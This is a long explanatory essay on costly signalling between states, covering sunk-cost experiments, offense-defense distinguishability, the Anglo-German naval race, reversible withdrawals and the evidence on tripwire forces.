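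Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, reviewed the examples of sunk-cost signals in the mainstream literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. They argue that a government with money to spend on showing resolve would rather improve its chances of victory or pay some of the costs of war in advance. Paying in advance may not be informative in itself. Slantchev cites a 2003 analysis by Rector that treated mobilisation purely as a partial prepayment and concluded that it had no signalling effect.

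In *Dynamic Screening*, Reich questions whether resolved states try to prove their resolve at all. A state that expects to do well in a war has little reason to spend money on avoiding one. Reich models a crisis in which each side can attack, concede or wait, and waiting carries small sunk costs. The most resolved states soon attack and the least resolved soon concede, so moderately resolved states wait the longest and incur the most sunk costs. On this view, a rival could reasonably interpret a long wait as hesitation, despite the sunk costs. The argument applies best to states that would be content to fight. A government that strongly prefers to keep what it has without a war still has a reason to show that it would fight for it.

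### How people judge costly threats

Quek tested the four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Every participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one kind of cost and one of three levels (0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly). In the sunk-cost version, participants read that X had already paid and could not recover the money whether or not it carried out its threat (supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*). Participants then judged how likely X was to carry out the threat, and Quek scored their answers from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

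| Kind of cost | Average score at cost 0 | Average score at cost 2 | Average score at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A sunk cost of 10 made the threat 0.85 points more believable than a costless one. With a sunk cost of 2, the average was slightly lower than for the costless threat, although a difference of that size could be chance. Tied-hands and installment costs also produced a slight dip followed by a rise, but an installment cost of 10 was not reliably better than no cost. Only reducible costs raised the score at both steps, by 1.84 points overall.

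The poor results for small payments fit Fearon's argument about half-measures. Participants could see that the scale ran to 10, so a state that paid only 2 may have looked unwilling to pay more. An exercise or deployment that a government chooses because it is affordable could fail for the same reason.

Comparisons between the four kinds of cost are less reliable. The costless threats differed only in their wording, but their average scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider gap than a sunk cost of 10 produced. Scores for reducible costs rose steeply partly because they started low. At a cost of 10 they reached 4.95, barely above the 4.91 for tied hands. Participants in the reducible-cost version also read that X would get its money back by carrying out the threat, so they may have concluded that X had gained a new reason to fight rather than that it had been determined all along.

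Costless threats did surprisingly well. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of the people who read a costless threat found it credible. In Quek's earlier signalling games with incentives, published in 2016, a costless threat deterred 51% of online players and 56% of players in a laboratory sample from MIT. Players assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but their opponents were equally likely to give way with or without the signal. The 2017 experiments had no group that read about the dispute without any threat, so they cannot show how much the words alone changed people's minds.

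Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, who have more experience of such decisions than ordinary citizens. According to Kertzer (2019), in *Resolve in international politics*, the sample included 89 current and former members, 64% of whom had served on the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee. Both the politicians and the Israeli public saw a state as more resolved when it sank costs or tied its hands. This gives some reason to take results from ordinary Americans seriously.

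The politicians disagreed about how credible the signals were. Their existing outlook on foreign policy affected their judgments, but their military and political experience did not. Dividing 89 people by outlook leaves small groups, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the finding suggests that experienced officials won't all interpret an expensive deployment the same way. A government trying to predict the effect of its signal would need to know who in the rival's government will interpret it.

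### Why expense is weaker evidence of peaceful aims

The experiments by Quek and by Yarhi-Milo and colleagues tested threats. Neither tested whether an expensive gesture makes a promise of restraint more believable, and there is a reason to expect a smaller effect in that case.

A state that wants a disputed province more will spend more to get it. Suppose the province is worth 30 to a determined state and 12 to a half-hearted one, and that a convincing show of resolve would secure it. If the show costs 20, a determined state gains 10 by making it, while a half-hearted state would lose 8. Only a determined state would make it, so the rival can infer that the state is determined. Any cost between 12 and 30 would allow the same inference.

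Suppose a state wants its rival to trust it and can make a gesture that would cost any state 10. Trust is worth 12 to a security-seeking state, which could then spend less on guarding against the rival, and 30 to an expansionist state, which could then attack a rival that has lowered its guard. If the gesture brings trust, the security-seeking state gains a net 2 and the expansionist state a net 20, so both would make it. A rival that put the probability that the state is security-seeking at 0.6 before the gesture therefore still puts it at 0.6 afterward, and the state has spent 10. If 0.6 is too low for the rival to lower its guard, the gesture brings no trust and neither kind of state has a reason to make it.

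Raising the price makes matters worse. At 20, only the expansionist state would still pay to be trusted. But a rival that understood this would treat the payment as a warning, so the expansionist state would not pay either. Above 30, neither kind of state would pay even for complete trust. A gesture that costs both kinds of state the same amount can reveal peaceful aims only if trust is worth more to the security-seeking state than to the expansionist one.

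An expansionist state that intends to attack within weeks may get little from trust that takes years to build. If trust were worth only 8 to it, it would not make a gesture costing 10, so the gesture would correctly identify the security-seeking state. A rival therefore has to judge what the sender would do with its trust before it can learn anything from the gesture's cost.

An expansionist state tends to gain more from being trusted when its power is growing, so restraint by a rising state is weaker evidence of its aims. Yoder recounts that in the early 2000s China had not yet shown any significant wish to overturn the international order, but some American observers noted that a hostile China would have behaved much the same way to avoid containment and keep its economy growing, and the United States hedged. A country that expected a large lead in AI would have a similar incentive to spend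 heavily on looking harmless until it had that lead.

Rising power, by contrast, makes threats more credible. A state willing to fight while it is weak will be more willing when it is strong. A rising state that cares little about an issue can back down and wait, so when a rising state stands firm, its rival has less reason to suspect a bluff.

Yoder also argues that a state's actions can reveal what it wants without revealing why. China's push for control of waters in the South China Sea could reflect an interest in natural resources, regional military power, command of shipping routes or national identity. The United States would have much more reason to worry if China's goal were command of shipping routes than if it were national identity, so China would have reason to stress identity whatever its real motive. In a bargaining dispute, by contrast, a state usually wants its rival to know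 what it values most, because it hopes for concessions there.

A state's refusal to pay is hard to interpret too. Helping to pay for shared international arrangements, such as an open trading system, can show support for them, but a state that likes those arrangements may still leave a richer country to pay. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not easily tell whether the United States, which was growing in power behind high tariffs, shared its preference for open trade. Washington has had the same difficulty telling whether China's reluctance to contribute reflects hostile aims or a wish to save money.

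A better gesture would cost the expansionist state more than the security-seeking one. If trust is worth 12 to the security-seeking state and 30 to the expansionist state, the gesture must cost the first no more than 12 and the second at least 30. Reducible costs could in principle create such a gap, since Quek's definition covers promises as well as threats. Suppose a government converts a tank factory to make tractors. A government that meant to keep the peace would recover much of the expense by selling tractors, but one planning a war would have to convert the factory back.

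Yoder doubts that peaceful states can often find gestures that burden them so little. Force cuts are unattractive because they leave a state vulnerable, and the other main military options in the literature have the same drawback: passing up easy expansion, accepting arms control and avoiding offensive weapons even when they are more efficient. A government with a second dangerous neighbour might need the tanks after all, and its burden could easily rise above 12.

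## Giving up the means of attack

Giving up forces that are useful mainly for conquest hurts an expansionist state more than a security-seeking one, because the expansionist state needs those forces to carry out its plans and the security-seeking state has little use for them.

In the earlier example, trust was worth 12 to a security-seeking state and 30 to an expansionist one. Suppose that either kind of state loses some defensive value, *d*, when it disbands a unit, and that an expansionist state also loses the unit's value in conquest, *c*, for a total loss of *d* + *c*. Observers can tell the two apart by whether they disband the unit if *d* is at most 12 and *d* + *c* is at least 30. The values below are invented.

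| What the state gives up | *d* | *c* | Loss to a security-seeking state | Loss to an expansionist state | Which states would do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A landing brigade | 3 | 35 | 3 | 38 | Only security-seeking states |
| A tank division | 20 | 60 | 20 | 80 | Neither kind |
| Worn-out landing craft | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | Both kinds |

Disbanding the landing brigade is a credible signal of peaceful intent because the brigade is useful almost only for attack. A rival can draw that conclusion only if it knows that the brigade has little other use. Disbanding the tank division would be very persuasive, but a peaceful state needs the tanks for defense. Scrapping the old landing craft proves nothing, because even a state planning an attack could do without them.

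### Telling attack from defence

*Offense-defense distinguishability* is how well outsiders can tell forces useful for attack from forces useful for defence. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, treats it as one of two main influences on how severe the security dilemma is. The other is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Together they produce four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
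|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive postures look alike | Security-seeking states arm and behave like aggressors, and crises tempt both sides to strike first | States still alarm one another, but can often find policies that leave both secure |
| Offensive and defensive postures look different | States can recognise an aggressor, but its attack may succeed | States can protect themselves without alarming others, and aggressors give themselves away |

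When offensive and defensive postures can be told apart and defence is at least as strong as attack, security-seeking states can recognise one another by the weapons they buy. They also get early warning of aggression, because an attacker must first build and deploy offensive weapons, which usually takes time and is hard to hide. A treaty banning the weapons that make attack possible also becomes an obvious option.

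Jervis thinks most of history has been closest to a world where defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive postures look alike, because states usually back up their fortifications with armies and mobile guns that can also attack. Observers then have to judge intent by the quantity of arms. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons.

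Chamberlain's suspicion was sound, but Jervis warns that this kind of inference often goes wrong because states underestimate how threatening they look to others.

### What different forces reveal

Jervis defines a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's territory. Few weapons meet this standard, and almost none are useful only for attack. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary during the disarmament talks of the early 1930s, argued that people could still classify many weapons as offensive or defensive without knowing exactly where the line between the two ran.

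Tanks can be used for both attack and defence, but an attacker may need them more. German tanks broke through the Ardennes in 1940, but a concentrated French armoured reserve might have cut them off. Jervis suggests asking what each side would have needed if the other had had no tanks. France could have done without them, but Germany would still have needed them to break through the French lines. Giving up tanks would therefore be strong evidence of peaceful aims, but few states would do it alone beside a neighbour that kept its own. A ban on both sides is more practical. Most countries at the interwar disarmament conferences agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to an attacker, although they reached no general ban.

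Military bridging equipment is a better candidate for a unilateral gesture. An army advancing into hostile territory must expect the defender to destroy the bridges ahead of it, while a defender on its own soil usually starts with its bridges standing. Removing pontoon units from a border region would slow an invasion but leave most of a country's defences intact. The Soviet Union included river-crossing units in the cuts it announced in 1988. But a defender may need pontoons to counterattack or to replace bombed bridges, and armies also use them after floods. The gesture is also a weak signal where no large river lies between the two sides.

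Amphibious lift, meaning the ships and craft that land troops on a hostile shore, matters most between countries separated by water. If a state gives it up, its overseas neighbours have less to fear, but its neighbours on land learn almost nothing about its intentions. A state with distant islands may also need landing ships to recover them. In 1981 the British government planned to retire its two assault ships, HMS *Fearless* and HMS *Intrepid*. It reversed the decision before Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and both ships then helped to retake the islands. Scrapping landing ships is also a less clear signal when a government can still move some troops by sea on civilian ferries.

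Air defences can support an attack, even though they have to wait for enemy aircraft to arrive. Jervis points out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield. Giving them up is also a poor signal of peaceful intent, since it exposes a peaceful state to bombing. The range of a state's aircraft is a better indication of its intent. Jervis argues that Israel and the United States would have been more alarmed in the early 1970s if the Soviet Union had supplied Egypt with long-range rather than short-range aircraft. A state that gives up its long-range bombers but keeps its interceptors loses much of its ability to strike deep into a neighbour's territory and little of its ability to protect its own.

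Fortifications are reassuring when a country builds them instead of mobile forces. Jervis thinks that a country with little more than fortresses, immovable artillery and their garrisons could hardly endanger its neighbours. But a country that also has a large mobile army can use forts to protect one border while it attacks across another. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer get in, the countries of Central Europe would have to rethink their foreign policies. The forts made a German attack on France look less likely, but they put Czechoslovakia in more danger.

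These examples lend some support to *The Myth of the Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, an article in the *Security and Strategy Journal*, which argues that attackers and defenders can both use any weapon, especially in combination. It adds that an expansionist state can display its defensive weapons and hide its offensive ones. That is a good reason to judge a state's whole posture instead of a list of its equipment. But observers can still take restraint as evidence of peaceful intent, as long as giving up a capability hurts an expansionist state more than a peaceful one. An army without bridges, fuel trucks or long-range aircraft may still be able to attack, but attacking will be harder.

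### Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels

Between two nuclear powers, each side's safety depends on being able to retaliate after an attack. Defences that protect one side's cities therefore threaten the other side, because a government that no longer fears retaliation could strike first or make new demands. Glaser cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as an example of restraint based on this reasoning. The United States and the Soviet Union essentially banned defences that would have endangered each other's ability to retaliate, partly to avoid an intensifying arms race.

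Missile submarines made it easier to tell retaliatory forces from offensive ones. Land-based missiles can destroy an enemy's missiles in their silos as well as its cities, so a state with many of them might be afraid or might be planning to strike first. Jervis judged in 1978 that submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were not the main weapon for attacking other submarines. A state could therefore build as many submarine missiles as it wanted without threatening the other side's retaliatory force. It could show restraint by giving up the means of hunting the other side's missile submarines.

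Even this distinction was imperfect. The United States also wanted anti-submarine forces to protect shipping in a long European war, and research into hunting submarines helped it learn how vulnerable its own submarines were. The distinction also weakened after the American Trident II missile entered service in 1990. The missile was accurate enough to threaten hardened targets such as missile silos, so an observer could no longer assume that submarine missiles were only for retaliation.

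### Defensive forces, unilateral cuts and arms control

In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), Charles Glaser argues that planners should consider how their forces affect an adversary's beliefs as well as how they would perform in a war. He says the effect depends partly on whether a state's offensive forces are *necessary* for its own security or *optional*. An adversary that analyses the military situation well is more likely to infer hostile aims from optional offence, although a government may also buy it as a bargaining chip or for domestic political reasons.

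A state that wants to reassure a rival can choose defensive forces, reduce its forces on its own or agree to mutual limits. Choosing defensive forces is usually the safest option. Glaser notes that a purely defensive strategy has most of the features of cooperation, even without an agreement. But an expansionist state may also choose defensive forces if they are the most efficient available. In that case, Yoder argues, only the most extreme expansionists would reveal themselves by buying offensive weapons.

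Unilateral cuts can be more persuasive, especially if the state gives up more than it can comfortably spare, but they carry more risk. Glaser stresses that an adversary can be both greedy and insecure. Cutting only offensive capability may calm such an adversary's fears, but a cut that also weakens the state's defences may tempt it to attack.

Arms control lowers the risk because the other side gives something up too. Glaser (2003) argues in *Structural Realism in a more complex world* that international institutions can provide information about cheating and give states a way to signal benign motives. But signing a balanced treaty is weak evidence of a state's aims, because an expansionist state could sign it without weakening its position relative to its rival. Yoder argues that an agreement is a credible signal only if it favours the other side, and such an agreement leaves the signatory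 more exposed.

Making an agreement safer can therefore make it less informative, and governments may reasonably prefer safety. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty protected each side's ability to retaliate, whether or not it changed what either side believed about the other's aims.

### Montgomery's objection

Evan Montgomery argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) that a security-seeking state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to reveal its motives. If offensive and defensive forces are indistinguishable, any cut too deep for an expansionist state to accept also weakens the defences of the state making it. Defensive realists, who think restraint often makes states safer than competition does, have answered that the risk is smaller when defence is distinguishable from offence and has the advantage. Montgomery argues that reassurance is no easier under those conditions.

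A strong defensive advantage encourages every state to buy defensive forces. An expansionist state that expects its attacks to fail gives up little by not preparing for them. To stand out, a security-seeking state would have to make a much larger concession, which could leave it unable to defend itself. If attack has the advantage, even a peaceful state may want offensive forces for its own protection. Montgomery concludes that states can safely reveal their motives only when offensive and defensive forces can be told apart and neither has the advantage.

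Suppose conquest is worth 100 to an expansionist state, so that by giving up offensive forces it loses 100 multiplied by the chance that an attack would have succeeded. Trust is still worth 30 to this state and 12 to a security-seeking state, and offensive forces are easy to tell apart from defensive ones.

| Military balance | Chance that an attack succeeds | Loss to an expansionist state | Loss to a security-seeking state | Which states give up offensive forces |
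|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defensive advantage | 5% | 5 | 0 | Both kinds |
| Neutral | 40% | 40 | 0 | Only security-seeking states |
| Strong offensive advantage | 70% | 70 | 20 | Neither kind |

In this example "neutral" covers a fairly wide range. The gesture separates the two kinds of state whenever an attack has at least a 30% chance of success and a peaceful state loses no more than 12 by relying on defence. Like the range of stakes in Kydd's game, this range depends on how much each side values being trusted.

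The calculation also depends on the assumption that trust is worth 30 to an expansionist state even when its attacks would probably fail. That is plausible if a rival that trusted it would neglect its defences. If the rival would stay well defended anyway, trust might be worth only 4, and an expansionist state would no longer accept a loss of 5 to get it. A modest gesture would then be informative despite the defensive advantage.

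States have less need to know one another's aims when attack is difficult, so Montgomery's point about defensive advantages also matters less than it seems. Glaser describes the defensive realist view that states can be very secure if defence is easier than attack and defensive preparations do not also make them better at attacking. A government in that position may never find out whether its neighbour is greedy, but it can be secure without knowing. Yoder reports that Glaser and Kydd both accept that choosing defence is costly for a peaceful state when offensive forces are more efficient. Glaser's case for restraint is weakest where attack is easy.

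Another reply is that no single concession has to settle the question. Tang and Montgomery (2007) debated uncertainty and reassurance in *Correspondence*. Tang is a defensive realist, and defensive realists often treat reassurance as a gradual process, in which a state takes a modest step and goes further if the response is encouraging.

Under Bayes' rule, several small steps can build as much trust as one more revealing act, provided the steps are independent. Suppose 80% of security-seeking states and 60% of expansionist states would take a particular small step. One such step raises the probability a rival assigns to the state being security-seeking from 0.6 to only 0.67. Five independent steps raise it to 0.86, the same as a single act that security-seeking states are four times as likely to perform. But an expansionist state patient enough to take the first four steps will probably take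 the fifth, so the later steps add less than this calculation implies. They add more if each one removes a capability that the state would need for an attack.

Other realists reject the conditions this debate depends on. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost invariably leads them to compete. If so, a neutral and distinguishable balance would rarely be enough to produce restraint. The Anglo-German naval race, one of Montgomery's three historical cases, shows how hard restraint can be when neither condition clearly holds.

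### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began building a large battle fleet in the late 1890s under Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of its Imperial Navy Office. In 1897 Tirpitz called Britain Germany's "most dangerous enemy" at sea, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. His first programme provided for 19 high-seas battleships and eight coastal ones, and a second law in 1900 raised the planned number of battleships to 38. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, published by 1914-1918-online, explains that Germany wanted two capital ships for every three British ones. This ratio would give it a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea and a means of pressing Britain to accept it as an equal world power.

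Tirpitz called this a "risk fleet". It had to be dangerous enough that Britain would avoid a fight, even if it could not beat the Royal Navy. In a memo of February 1900, reproduced in GHDI's *The "Risk Fleet"*, the naval office considered attacking British merchant shipping with cruisers instead, but rejected the idea because Britain had far more overseas bases and ships. Germany therefore concentrated on battleships for use close to home.

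British leaders studied these ships and concluded that Germany had built them to fight Britain. Jervis's general rule is that a short range makes a warship look defensive, because it can operate only near its own coast, but the German coast was close to Britain's. Weapons and Warfare argues that heavily gunned, heavily armoured ships with a short range, stationed just across the North Sea, could only be meant to challenge British control of European waters. The threat was worse because Britain had built its main defended harbours along the Channel for wars against France, as Defence in Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) points out, and its North Sea coast was much more exposed.

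The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring British forces nearer to Berlin. In Glaser's terms, Grey saw the British fleet as necessary and the German one as optional. Jervis calls the British view half correct. Germany had built its navy for use against Britain, but British leaders overlooked how easily their own navy could seize German colonies and stop German trade. Neither country could give up battleships without giving up some protection.

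In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made older ones obsolete and reduced the value of Britain's large existing fleet. The new Liberal government did try restraint. It ordered three big armoured ships in 1906–07, three in 1907–08 and two in 1908–09, although the previous government had planned to order four a year. It also proposed that the Hague peace conference of 1907 discuss arms limits. Germany refused to discuss them, and many Germans saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve Britain's lead. In 1908 Germany raised its own rate to four ships a year.

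The German reaction was understandable. Britain still had the world's largest navy, and it could have made the same small cuts to save money even if it wanted to dominate Germany. Larger cuts would have been more convincing but would have exposed Britain to the danger Grey described. This fits Montgomery's argument that a state often can't make a persuasive concession safely.

In 1909 Britain ordered eight capital ships because it feared that Germany was secretly building even faster. German building did not accelerate as much as expected. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a settlement. Germany would slow its building only if Britain promised to stay neutral in a continental war. This condition made British leaders more suspicious of Germany's plans for Europe, and they refused. Germany passed another naval law that year. By 1914 its fleet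 was still about 40% smaller than Britain's, according to *Tirpitz Plan*, short of the two-to-three ratio. The programme had also pushed Britain closer to France.

Germany could perhaps have reassured Britain more by relying on mines, torpedo boats, submarines and coastal guns instead of battleships. These would have made an attack on its ports dangerous without giving it control of the North Sea. They would not have protected its colonies or distant trade, so even a peaceful Germany would have given something up by choosing them. But a Germany that wanted to coerce Britain would have given up more, because it could not have used a coastal force to put pressure on Britain. By building battleships, Germany gave Britain some real evidence of its aims, so the naval race is a poor example of two purely security-seeking states frightening each other by mistake.

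Germany did show restraint later, but its reasons made its intentions hard to judge. In February 1913 Tirpitz indicated that Germany could accept a ratio of ten battleships to Britain's sixteen. Germany was then preparing a large expansion of its army, and Grey attributed Tirpitz's new tone to the cost of that expansion rather than to goodwill towards Britain.

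## Deployments that are hard to reverse

Germany could have passed another naval law and abandoned the restraint it offered in 1913, but Britain would still have had time to respond because a battleship took two years or more to build. Tanks can return to a border with much less warning. A government that pulls a division back on Monday may be able to return it by the weekend, so the withdrawal is poor evidence of what it will do next month.

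Even if the partial withdrawal that Putin announced shortly before invading Ukraine had been real, it would have been easy to reverse. Russia would have moved the troops to bases only a few days' travel away, so it could still have attacked at short notice.

### Comparing reversal time with response time

A rival can test a withdrawal by asking whether the state could restore its old posture before the rival was ready. If *R* is the time the state needs to restore the posture, *N* the time the rival needs to notice and *A* the time it then needs to act, the rival's margin is

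*R* − (*N* + *A*)

If the state can return its forces faster than the rival can prepare, it could attack while the rival is still unprepared. The rival should also ask how much returning them would cost, because a patient aggressor may not mind a long delay.

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a tank brigade is stationed on a rival's border. If it withdrew and later returned, the rival would need 5 days to notice and 25 days to bring up enough reserves.

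| What the state does with the brigade | Time to restore it | Cost to restore it, as a share of the price of a new brigade | Rival's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves it 300 kilometres back | 6 days | 1% | −24 days |
| Stores the tanks and sends the crews home | 75 days | 10% | 45 days |
| Destroys the tanks and disbands the crews | 3 years | 100% | About 35 months |

Moving the brigade back costs an expansionist state almost nothing, so it can easily copy a peaceful state's gesture. If the tanks are in storage, the rival can have its reserves in place 45 days before the brigade is ready to fight. An expansionist state planning to attack this year would therefore lose the advantage of surprise, but one planning to attack in ten years could wait and pay the 10% later. Destroying the brigade would force even the patient state to buy a new one.

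The rival's behaviour also affects the margin. If it feels safe enough to send its reservists home, it might need 60 days to act instead of 25, which would cut the margin for stored tanks from 45 days to 10. If the state could also hide the first three weeks of work at the depot, the margin would fall to −11 days. A rival should therefore calculate the margin from the response time it would have after relaxing, and watch the depots closely so that work there is harder to hide. The same comparison works for other assets a state might place out of easy reach, such as computer chips held abroad.

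The delay also puts a security-seeking state at risk. If a different neighbour attacked, the state would be without the brigade for 75 days, or for three years if it had destroyed the tanks. This is a version of Montgomery's objection that persuasive gestures leave a peaceful state exposed. Storage is a reasonable compromise for a government that wants to be able to change course if its rival does not reciprocate.

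### Present aims and future choices

Destroying tanks can reveal what a government wants now and limit what later governments can do. Either effect can occur without the other. A state that loses its tanks in a depot fire can't attack soon, but the fire isn't evidence of what the state wants. A state that cooperates in the first round of Kydd's game may reveal its aims but remains free to defect in the second.

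Reversibility matters most when a rival worries about a change of government. Suppose a gesture raises the rival's estimate of the probability that a state is security-seeking to 0.86, but a security-seeking government has a 20% chance of losing power to an expansionist one within five years. The rival's estimate for five years ahead is then only 0.86 × 0.8, or about 0.69. New leaders could return a withdrawn brigade within a week, but they would need much longer to replace destroyed weapons, such as the missiles the superpowers eliminated under the INF Treaty of 1987.

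A rival benefits from this limit even if it trusts nobody in the other government. It may therefore value a gesture for the warning time it provides but learn little about why the state made it. A state might scrap its tanks because it is peaceful or short of money, or because a stronger power forced it to.

### Schelling's tripwire

A state can also show that it will fight by making its own retreat harder. A threat to fight for another country needs more than words to be credible. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, begins with this problem. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but Schelling had heard French people doubt that they would defend France.

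Schelling's basic example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. The army can no longer retreat, so an enemy that might have kept advancing in the hope that it would withdraw has to decide whether an attack is worth a battle. Schelling thought that Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, had done something similar by moving many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island close to the Communist-held mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult, so they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them.

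In Schelling's view, the United States gave up ways of backing out "not just to display our intentions but to adopt those intentions". Doing this can therefore change what a state will do as well as reveal what it already wanted to do.

The best-known application is the *tripwire*, a force too small to stop or seriously slow an attack but placed where an attacker would have to fight it. West Berlin had about 7,000 American troops among roughly 12,000 Allied ones, surrounded by much larger Communist forces. Schelling described what they could do: "Bluntly, they can die". Their deaths would damage American prestige and might create a public demand for revenge, so a president would find it hard to abandon the city. The political damage from abandoning it is a tied-hands cost, while the garrison's upkeep is an installment cost.

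A tripwire deters only if the deaths of its troops would make intervention more likely despite the danger of a larger war, and if the attacker foresees this before it attacks. Schelling made both steps sound almost automatic, but later researchers have questioned each.

### Nuclear weapons on an ally's territory

In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) compared the deterrent effects of alliances and foreign nuclear deployments, using a new dataset of deployments between 1950 and 2000. They found that a formal alliance with a nuclear state had a significant deterrent benefit, but that placing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory did not increase it.

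This finding is evidence against the idea that an expensive, visible deployment is necessarily more convincing than a signed treaty. Such weapons may still deter some attacks, since governments may put them where an attack is already more likely, which would make them look less effective in the data. Governments may also deploy these weapons for reasons other than deterrence. In a dissertation on American deployments, Sorg found support for explanations based on assuring allies and projecting power, but not for those based on deterring attacks on allies.

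### The record of small deployments

In *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough* (2021), Poast and Reiter argue that troops abroad deter attacks through their ability to fight rather than the likelihood that they would die. An attacker that expects to win before reinforcements arrive may be willing to kill a small garrison. Once it holds the territory, it can dig in and make a counterattack harder. A tripwire's success therefore depends on whether reinforcements can arrive before the attacker takes the territory.

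The main case is Korea. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, and estimated the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin refused, citing the American troops as one reason. By September, North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 of them remained. In April 1950 Stalin approved an invasion on the understanding that it would be, in his words, "quick and speedy". When he heard of American casualties after the attack began in June, he urged Kim to hurry.

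Korea is good evidence that a small force can fail to deter, but weaker evidence that it failed only because it was small. By removing most of its troops, the United States may have made Stalin doubt both its interest in South Korea and its ability to defend the country. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson also gave a speech that seemed to leave South Korea outside the American defence perimeter, though later archival work suggests that it had little influence on Stalin, who continued to worry about American intervention. The Soviet nuclear test and the Communist victory in China, both in 1949, had also changed the wider balance of power. The United States did intervene, so Stalin was wrong to expect that a fast invasion would prevent it.

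German planning before 1914 fits the argument about capability. Alfred von Schlieffen, who designed Germany's plan to defeat France quickly by marching through Belgium, wrote in 1912 that the march would certainly succeed against the Belgian army alone but would be very difficult if the British army was present. Britain had no troops in Belgium when the war began. A few hundred British soldiers would hardly have delayed the Germans, though a large force might have. But Belgium's neutrality would have made any peacetime garrison politically difficult.

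West Berlin is the usual evidence that tripwire forces deter attacks. Poast and Reiter reply that declassified archives show no Soviet plan to invade the city in 1948–49 or 1958–61, so the garrison had no attack to deter. Berlin therefore doesn't prove that tripwires work or that they fail. Soviet leaders might never have considered an invasion partly because they took the danger of war for granted.

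*Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, a RAND report by Frederick, Watts and colleagues (2020), concludes that reinforcing Berlin with American troops during the 1961 crisis, together with plans to strengthen American forces across Europe, changed Soviet views of American commitment and helped to calm the crisis. Those plans involved much more than the original garrison, so the case does not separate the symbolic value of the troops in Berlin from the military value of the forces behind them.

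The deaths of American servicemen have not always led to escalation. The United States eventually withdrew from Lebanon after losing troops there in 1983 and from Somalia after losing troops in 1993. In October 1941 German submarine attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans, and President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. None of these forces was a garrison defending a treaty ally. Abandoning an ally's defense might have damaged the country's reputation more.

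Public anger can also be strong without deterring anyone. Poast and Reiter note that Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990 all wrongly expected the American or British public to accept their attacks. Even if a defender is willing to fight, a tripwire fails if the attacker doesn't believe it.

### Would the public support a war?

In a survey experiment, Ward and Musgrave (2018, Good Authority) asked 1,200 people on Mechanical Turk to each judge five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. The researchers randomly varied 15 features, including how many American troops were in the victim country. The table gives the approximate change in support for American intervention.

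| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops present | No troops | +3 percentage points |
| Tens of thousands of American troops present | No troops | +3 points |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 points |
| Intervention would probably fail | Almost certain success | −15 points |
| More than 10,000 American casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 points |

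The 3-point increase came from the presence of troops whom the aggressor had not directly attacked, so it does not measure how people would react to their deaths. Musgrave and Ward examined attacks on troops in a later working paper, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). In two further experiments, attacks increased support for escalation only modestly, and the answers fitted a desire for revenge better than concern for the country's reputation. In a talk on this research, *Broken Escalator?*, Musgrave concluded that confident claims about tripwires as strong hand-tying signals needed revision.

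Other experiments give tripwires a little more support. Michael Tomz found that when a president threatened an invader and then backed down, people disapproved more if the initial fighting had killed 20 Americans. But people can disapprove of a president for backing down without supporting a war, and survey participants may react less strongly to fictional deaths than to real ones. Leaders also have some influence over whether the public demands revenge.

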